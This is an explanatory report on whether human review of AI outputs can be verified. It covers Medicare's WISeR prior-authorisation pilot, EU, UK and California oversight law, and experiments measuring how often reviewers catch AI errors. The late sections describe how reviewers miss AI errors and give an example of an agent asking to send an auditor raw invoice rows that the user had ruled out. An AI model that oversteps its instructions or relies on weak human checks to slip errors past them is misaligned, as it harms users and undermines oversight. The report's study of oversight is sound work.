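# Can human review of AI outputs be verified, and what follows for liability and insurance?

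## What is human review of AI output, and who needs proof of it?

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, before it takes effect or soon afterwards, and has the power to change or reject it. The output may be a diagnosis, a legal brief, a credit decision or a recommendation to refuse a benefit. Organisations that use AI often promise review as a safeguard against the system's mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. When a mistake gets through and someone suffers a loss, whether anyone actually checked the output can affect who pays for the loss and whether an insurer will cover it.

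In a nominal review, a person signs off on the output but does not judge it independently, or lacks the time, information or authority to do so. A review is verifiable when an outsider can establish that it took place, and how good it was, from evidence other than the organisation's word. A review can be effective without being verifiable. For example, if a radiologist studies every scan with care but records only the word "agree", nobody else can confirm the quality of the work. Conversely, a deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as distinct from the developer, which builds or supplies it) may keep long, orderly logs of reviews in which nobody read anything.

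### From the model to the signature to the harm

A well-documented example comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to ask in advance if they want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services. Private contractors assess the requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs this pilot programme, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction).

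CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes how contractors handle a request. A doctor submits it with the patient's records. The contractor checks that it is complete, then uses "enhanced technology" and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage criteria. If the request meets the criteria, the contractor issues a provisional approval. Otherwise, a clinician must do a medical review and confirm the finding before the contractor sends a refusal. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. The contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the clinician's review first among the safeguards against improper refusals.

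Suppose the software misses a page about an earlier treatment that failed, and so marks a request for a spinal injection as unsupported. The clinician opens the case, sees the finding and confirms it. The patient gets a refusal letter and goes without the injection while their doctor resubmits the request.

Patients in the pilot have reported similar harm. The newsletter article *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, relays the Seattle Times's account of a man who was wrongly refused a treatment that let him walk without pain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records, which Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. EFF found that two contractors alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first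 three months. Doctors wrote of patients in severe pain, though the complaints EFF quotes concern delay more than wrong decisions.

An outsider can infer very little about the review from a wrongful refusal alone. The clinician may have confirmed the refusal without reading the file, or read the file and deferred to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. They may also have examined everything and made their own mistake, or never been shown the missing page. The signature looks the same in all four cases, even though the blame would differ.

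*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from hospital diagnosis. An AI tool analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor then interprets the images and decides on treatment. If the tool misses a bleed and the doctor agrees with it, the patient goes untreated. Another expert can later establish from the scan that the reading was wrong, but it is much harder to reconstruct how closely the first doctor looked.

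### Forms of review

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements that have little in common. One typical definition is human input "at some level" of the process. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) calls this definition practically meaningless and compares the phrase's promotional use to greenwashing.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a more useful distinction, based in effect on what happens if the person does nothing. It calls the person a gate if nothing happens without their act. The WISeR clinician is a gate for refusals, and most people picture a gate when they hear that a human reviews each output. If the system goes ahead unless someone steps in, the person is a switch. Examples are an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and an official who has a short window in which to veto. In later sampling, someone goes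 through logs or past decisions every day or every week and can adjust the system or have it retrained, but the decisions in the sample have already taken effect. A delayed review is not later sampling if an office holds back the day's decisions until a reviewer has been through the batch, because the reviewer can still stop any of them.

These forms of review leave different evidence. A gate always produces a record, because nothing proceeds until a person acts, but the record shows only that they acted, not whether they thought about the decision. Monitoring may produce no record when it goes well, so an attentive operator who sees nothing wrong can leave no more evidence than an absent one. Sampling produces findings that an outsider can read, but they cover only the sampled cases and come too late to help the people involved.

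Baum and Laux argue against ranking the gate above other forms of review. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is not overseeing anything, they argue, and a well-prepared monitor may protect people better. A gatekeeper is also part of the process they are supposed to check. Where no one else can do the frontline job, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at a higher level who looks at patterns across cases. Gaube and colleagues likewise distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the AI's performance, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts.

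WISeR combines several of these. Clinicians act as gates, and CMS audits decisions afterwards. For advance requests, however, the express duty to have a clinician confirm the result applies only to refusals. According to EFF, one contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. A promise of human review may therefore cover only one kind of error, in this case wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals.

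### Occurrence, quality and effect

Arguments about human review tend to conflate three questions: whether a review happened, whether the reviewer was competent and attentive, and whether the review reduced errors. Each needs different evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

It is easiest to document that a review occurred. A login, a timestamp and a signature are all evidence of this, provided that the person who logged in and signed looked at the output and had the power to reject it.

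The quality of a review depends on the reviewer and on working conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists conditions for effective oversight, including the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, and self-control. Independence also matters, and it can fade unnoticed. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its models influence which patients the clinician thinks are in danger, even when the clinician overrules it.

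Measuring the effect of review requires some knowledge of the right answers. The relevant figure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is easier to obtain but less informative. *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post by Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, points out that a reviewer who overrides often and is usually wrong adds errors while satisfying the requirement for review.

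In Texas, contractors initially approved 62% of WISeR requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, according to a Healthcare Dive report of a statement by EFF, which relied on a Washington Post article. The increase suggests that reviewers changed many results, but it does not show that the additional approvals were correct. It is also unclear from this third-hand account whether reviewers saw the original files or resubmissions with better documents.

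*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test compliance with oversight rules. An auditor with a checklist confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to over-trust machines, and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly. Checklists take few resources, but an organisation can pass one even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they need specialist staff, their results may not carry over to other settings, and they may need repeating after a software update or a change of personnel. Even a good experiment measures only how reviewers perform in general, so it cannot establish whether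 a doctor properly examined a particular scan.

### Why the paperwork looks the same

Writing a reasoned refusal letter used to take time and relevant knowledge, so the letter was modest evidence that a person had thought about the case. CMS requires refusal letters to include a "detailed explanation for the decision", but software can now draft one whether or not a clinician has opened the file, which makes the letter much weaker evidence of review. A polished letter may also hide doubt. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported outputs into finished documents that no longer show their original uncertainty.

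The review record ought to make up for this. It should show who approved what and when, how long they spent, what material they used and why they approved it, but often it holds only a name and a time. According to Kovrr, broken encryption throws errors and a broken monitoring system stops sending alerts, but a review step that has become a formality keeps producing approvals. Kovrr calls human oversight the only control in an AI programme with this defect. That is probably too strong, since any routine countersignature has the same weakness, and Kovrr sells a remedy. But the contrast with technical controls is sound. Kasneci and Kasneci, who have no product to sell, similarly conclude that where reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, a recorded review may do little to show that the organisation could have detected or stopped an error.

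WISeR's first months show which failures a regulator notices. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors. CMS objected to 459 cases still waiting for a decision letter at one company, letters never sent at another, and blank or incomplete letters at a third, where it also questioned the pattern of refusals. Nearly all of these are paperwork failures. CMS would have had much less to object to if a contractor's clinicians had confirmed refusals without reading them but its letters had gone out complete and on time. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, replied that its problems "did not affect the clinical review process". That may well be true, but nobody could confirm it from the letters.

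A deployer can get better evidence, for instance by placing seeded errors (known wrong outputs) in the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Ordinary case files do not contain this kind of evidence.

### Who needs proof, and what they can see

The injured person usually sees the least evidence of the review. CMS's list of minimum contents for a WISeR refusal letter includes an explanation of the refusal, the ways to resubmit or appeal, and the patient's doctor's right to request a conversation with a clinician on resubmission. The list does not include the reviewer's name, the time they spent or the material they examined.

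To recover damages for negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. The claimant normally bears the burden of proof, which in a civil case means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. A patient with a missed bleed may therefore have to prove both that the doctor's review was careless and that a careful one would have found the bleed. Strict liability, which many legal systems apply to manufacturers of defective products, removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant must still prove the defect and that it caused the damage. The European Union proposed and then withdrew a directive on AI liability. Wilson and colleagues note that the draft left out systems in which a human played a part, which created a perverse incentive for companies to say that a human was in the loop and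 give no further detail.

Discovery lets a court see more than the patient can. In this pre-trial stage, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is broad in the United States and narrower in many other countries. It may reveal system logs, staffing levels and the number of cases each reviewer handled in a day, but only if someone recorded them.

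Regulators routinely receive data, but not always the data that would settle whether human review took place. WISeR contractors must report approvals and denials, the time taken to reach decisions and the number of appeals, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The time taken to reach a decision doesn't show how long a clinician spent reading. CMS's audits compare decisions with the coverage criteria, so they check the accuracy of the result and only indirectly the reviewer's attention. The public receives less information than regulators do. EFF (2026) alleged in its complaint that people outside the programme lacked the information to assess its risks, and it took a lawsuit to release the guide that describes the audits.

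A client, such as a hospital that sends scans to an outside reading service or a company that commissions a legal opinion, sees the finished work and anything else its contract lets it inspect. CMS is in effect a client as well as a regulator, because it hired the contractors, and it can withhold their pay.

Insurers also need proof of human review. A liability policy pays the sums that the insured party owes to others, in return for a premium. Before agreeing to a policy, the insurer assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it, at what price and on what terms. This is called underwriting. One possible term is an exclusion, a clause that removes a category of loss, such as anything arising from the use of AI. During underwriting, the insurer mostly has the applicant's own description of its review process. A negligence case may depend on one review on one day, but an insurer can price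 a policy without knowing about any single review if it has a credible catch rate across thousands. Without that rate, it has trouble telling a careful applicant from a careless one, or noticing if the insured party becomes less careful once covered (moral hazard).

Reviewers need proof as well. A clinician who read the whole file and reasonably agreed with the software may face the same accusation as a colleague who clicked through without reading it. If the system stored only the click, both have the same record to defend themselves with.

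## What does the law count as meaningful human review?

Rules on human review take two forms. Some require a person to check the output, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems and a California statute does before an insurer refuses medical care. Others restrict decisions that software makes alone, or attach extra duties to them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its amended UK version and California's privacy regulations work this way. An organisation can avoid this second set of rules by showing that a person took a real part in the decision, so it has a reason to describe a nominal review as a real one. Much of the law on "meaningful" review is meant to stop organisations from avoiding the rules this way.

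### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer. Article 14 mainly concerns the developer. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer must build in some safeguards where feasible, and can specify others for the deployer to put in place. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any given case, and stop the system safely.

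These are all abilities, so a developer could largely satisfy Article 14 by supplying a bank with a lending tool that has a clear display, an honest account of its error rates and a working override button, even if the bank's loan officers never pressed the button. The article regulates what reviewers do in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the double check for police, migration, border and asylum work.

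Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. But the deployer may organise its own resources for oversight, and the article does not limit how many cases one person may handle.

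*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of labour. The developer has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the causes include people's work setting. The hospital, not the developer, decides how many scans a doctor must read in a shift, for example. A duty to enable awareness may also be hard to enforce, according to the paper.

A more general training duty has become weaker. The original Act required all developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires only measures that support the development of AI literacy, without requiring them to guarantee any individual's level. The Article 26 duty to appoint competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems still applies.

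Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that developers, deployers and authorities can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs mainly record what the system did, rather than what its reviewer did. The log of a credit-scoring tool might show an applicant's data, the score and the time, but not what the loan officer did next. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. Six months is also short for liability, because injured people in many countries have years to bring a claim.

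Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person is involved, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which it is used. A company that has a recruiter check the results of its CV-ranking software therefore still has a high-risk system. The draft is not binding, and it leaves the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to later guidelines.

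Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft more narrowly. He says that human involvement does not change the classification if the person cannot in fact overturn the output, which suggests that it might if the person can. The wording in both legal summaries does not allow for that possibility. The Act does exempt some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but that exemption depends on the system's role in the decision.

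None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

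A developer that follows a harmonised standard (an official technical standard that the EU has endorsed) is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but most of these standards have not been published yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

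The GDPR has applied since 2018. Bauer overlooks it in concluding that, until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human behind an AI service is a real safeguard.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The refusal of a loan is the usual example. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Human review before the decision may therefore keep the case outside Article 22, and review afterwards can serve as a remedy.

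Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid the article through token human oversight. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

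Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how much a person is involved and at what stage. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a lender whose staff review decisions carefully but keep no record of doing so may struggle to show that Article 22 does not apply.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank then refused the loan. When the applicant asked what lay behind the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

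The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said lenders almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation of an automated decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

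Under the judgment, nominal review is a problem for the supplier of a score as well as for its user. A credit agency cannot rely on a bank employee's formal signature on the refusal if that employee nearly always follows the score. The judgment also points to evidence that an outsider could obtain, which is how often the final decision matches the machine's recommendation. But the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous because careful reviewers of a very accurate system would also agree with it often.

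### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in domestic law with a test under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement in taking it. All the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to *Human review*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

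The Act does not define meaningful involvement. It names one factor that an organisation must consider, which is how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). Ministers can also make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

UK law now allows organisations to fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter conditions where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision. If a bank employee merely clicks through an application, the applicant may therefore lose the right to a proper human review because the bank claims to have already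 carried one out.

California's regulations are more specific. Section 7001 defines automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A client note from the law firm Sidley, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, treats this test as part of a wider trend in state rules towards scrutinising the level of human review.

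The Californian test covers reviewers' conduct as well as their ability, so an expert with full authority who approves an output without analysing it does not meet the test. From 2027, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or health care, must give people notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The final version dropped those words, so a business whose reviewers meet the test now has none of these duties, which makes a claim of human review more valuable.

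### A clinician's decision

Some health insurance laws reserve certain decisions for a qualified person. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids state-regulated health plans and health insurers to let an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

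Medicare's WISeR pilot similarly requires a clinician to confirm each refusal, but SB 1120 is more explicit about what the clinician must consider. Both protect patients against wrongful refusals and let software approve requests without a clinician. SB 1120 also requires insurers to let state regulators inspect their AI tools. Under a separate California requirement, a refusal sent to the treating doctor must name the professional responsible. The doctor then knows whom to call, but not whether that professional read the patient's history or a summary that the software wrote.

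### Five elements and their evidence

The rules differ in wording and scope, but they all deal with the same five elements: competence, information, time, authority and independence. They are most explicit about competence and authority. Under most of them, the reviewer should also look at more than the AI's output.

The legal texts described here are weakest on time, and none sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum caseload. The closest provision in the AI Act requires deployers to give their overseers "necessary support". The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also expects reviewers to be independent, which the laws mostly leave implicit.

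| Element | Where the rules express it | What a regulator could inspect | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | AI Act, Article 26; GDPR guidelines; California section 7001; SB 1120 | Licences, qualifications, training records, test results | Whether the reviewer understood this particular output |
| Information | AI Act, Article 14; GDPR guidelines; section 7001; SB 1120 | Screen design, instructions, records of which files the reviewer opened | Whether they read and weighed what was on the screen |
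| Time | ICO guidance; indirectly, "support" in Article 26 | Caseloads, staffing levels, timestamps | What the reviewer did while the case was open |
| Authority | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; GDPR guidelines; section 7001 | Job descriptions, software permissions, records of overrides and their reasons | Fear of blame for overruling a system that turns out to be right |
| Independence | ICO guidance; two separate checks for biometric matches under Article 14 | Reporting lines, pay terms, whether the reviewer sees the AI's answer first | Whether the reviewer formed a view of their own |

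Workload records are better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was real. Someone who closes 400 files in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, and a regulator can reasonably conclude that they did not study long medical histories. If the same person closes ten files, the regulator knows only that they had time to read them.

Formal authority can also be misleading. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes how England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A document search would have exposed that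 defect. The EDPS also describes reviewers who have the power to override a system but are afraid to use it, and they would be much harder to detect.

### Can a regulator check more than procedure?

Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, objects that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. An inspector can see that the deployer appointed and trained someone, but Bauer considers this a poor proxy for the ability itself. The evidence can be even weaker. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that need to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

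The objection is largely correct about the evidence the AI Act requires organisations to produce. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, and for most systems the logs don't have to cover the reviewer's work.

But a regulator can observe a reviewer's capability. Langer and colleagues describe experiments that measure it directly by giving overseers faulty outputs. Regulators also have powers that most clients lack. The Digital Omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and appoint independent auditors. These powers cover only part of the market, chiefly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. An authority that has them could watch reviewers at work or ask an auditor to test them, and the pending standards and guidelines could recommend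 such tests.

A skilled reviewer with good tools may still click through the last 30 cases on a Friday afternoon without properly assessing them. Article 14 barely covers this failure because it is mostly about what reviewers are able to do. Section 7001 and SB 1120 do cover it, because they require the reviewer to analyse the output or consider the patient's history. However, it is harder to establish what someone did in one case than what they can do in general, so these more demanding rules are also harder to enforce.

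The EDPS accepts that putting a person in the process is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes, so it defines oversight by results. Human involvement is meaningful if it improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The EDPS also proposes a presumption of automation, under which the deployer should treat a system as if it were operating on its own, and apply effective oversight to it, when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS cites HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool.

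This approach sensibly puts the burden on the deployer, which can collect evidence about its reviewers far more easily than an outsider can. However, the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so the presumption does not bind a court. A definition based on results is also awkward for very accurate systems. If a careful reviewer checks 1,000 correct outputs and properly approves them all, the decisions are no better than before, yet it would be odd to call the review a formality. Judging that reviewer would require knowing what they would have done with a wrong output.

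The ICO is more practical and lists what it expects organisations to do. They should log reviewers' decisions, including overrides and the considerations behind them, and check that reviewers have suitable qualifications and enough time. They should also document how reviewers will test the system's accuracy, including the sampling method, target accuracy rates and tolerances for error. If they outsource the review, they should check that the contractor carries it out as directed. These measures give an inspector much more to check than an organisational chart does, but most of them concern procedure, and a reviewer or their software can write plausible reasons after a careless decision.

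One item on the ICO's list, "mystery shopping", tests how reviewers behave. An organisation deliberately feeds misleading information into the process to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO includes this among its "options to consider", not among the ways to meet its expectations.

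## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Researchers usually measure catch rates by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. In experiments published in 2026, overall rates ranged from about 14% to about 76%. The results depend heavily on the task, how common the errors are and what the reviewer can see, so no single figure describes how well people review AI. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and software development, and it is uncertain how far it applies to other work, such as benefits or loan decisions.

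### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task by using software, for example by running commands or sending files. Many agents pause before a risky step and ask a person to approve it.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the coding agent's maker, Anthropic, reports a large test of such approvals. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

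Reviewers did better in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty volunteers each ruled on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In the paper's main example, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, but the file contains raw invoice rows, which a reviewer can learn only from the agent's earlier steps.

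Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description caught 45% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 57% for those who saw the exact details of the action, and 68% for those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. It reached 76% when the interface linked the relevant steps in a single statement, although chance could explain the increase from 68% to 76%.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate was 17% for self-rated beginners and 57% for advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

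Participants who missed defects were usually confident in the finished code, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures. A reviewer can therefore sincerely assure a client or a court that an output was sound and still be wrong.

### Doctors, recruiters and wrong advice

Medical trials tend to score the doctor's final answer rather than count the errors caught. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free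 advice.

The averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation harms a doctor who reads it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that half of the first group's cases came with sound advice and that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a catch rate. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that the AI made its doctors more accurate, even if they gave up a correct answer in about a third of such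 cases.

Results from other studies vary widely. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI, though more when its advice was correct.

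The catch rate is the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, but some reassuring figures are shares of all cases. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 0.2% of observations. Those observations include the ones in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong AI answers that the pathologists accepted could be much higher.

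An often-cited figure from 2023 can mislead in the other direction. In a randomised crossover study cited by Bauer, Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. That is a share of the errors made, not the share of the AI's mistakes that the clinicians missed. It doesn't measure how often errors occur, so a department with ten errors a year and one with 200 could both report the same share.

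Doctors may also defer less in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. The classifier performed close to chance, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the AI's assessments. The comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed.

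*BiasLab* (2026) summarises a hiring experiment in which people without AI assistance selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a race-biased AI made recommendations, people chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. A recruiter who examines one shortlist may find nothing wrong, because a biased recommendation can look reasonable on its own and the bias shows only across many decisions. Baum and Laux's independent overseer, who looks at patterns across cases, would have a better chance of finding it.

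### Why reviewers miss errors

One possible cause of automation bias is anchoring, in which the machine's answer becomes the starting point for the reviewer's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The "AI" was simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice.

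Anchoring cannot explain every case in which reviewers accept an AI's error. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's, and some then dropped a correct answer and deferred to the AI.

Rare errors are also harder to catch, because a reviewer who has approved many correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect a wrong one. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may account for part of that decline. Vigilance faded much faster in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants who had just seen the agent's code fail a check fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. Those who completed one correct task in between fixed only one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

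Errors are far more common in most experiments than in a system that a sensible organisation would use. For example, half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong. These experiments therefore probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in a system that errs once in 100 outputs. For the same reason, improving an AI system could make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

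Time pressure gives reviewers a reason to skip checks they know how to do. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and more than 30 seconds with either of the two interfaces that produced the highest catch rates. A deployer that budgets only 16 seconds per decision therefore can't expect those catch rates.

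An AI's explanation can expose a bad argument, but it can also lead the reviewer to think that no further checking is necessary. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI sometimes contradicted a physician's correct answer. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI in the cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

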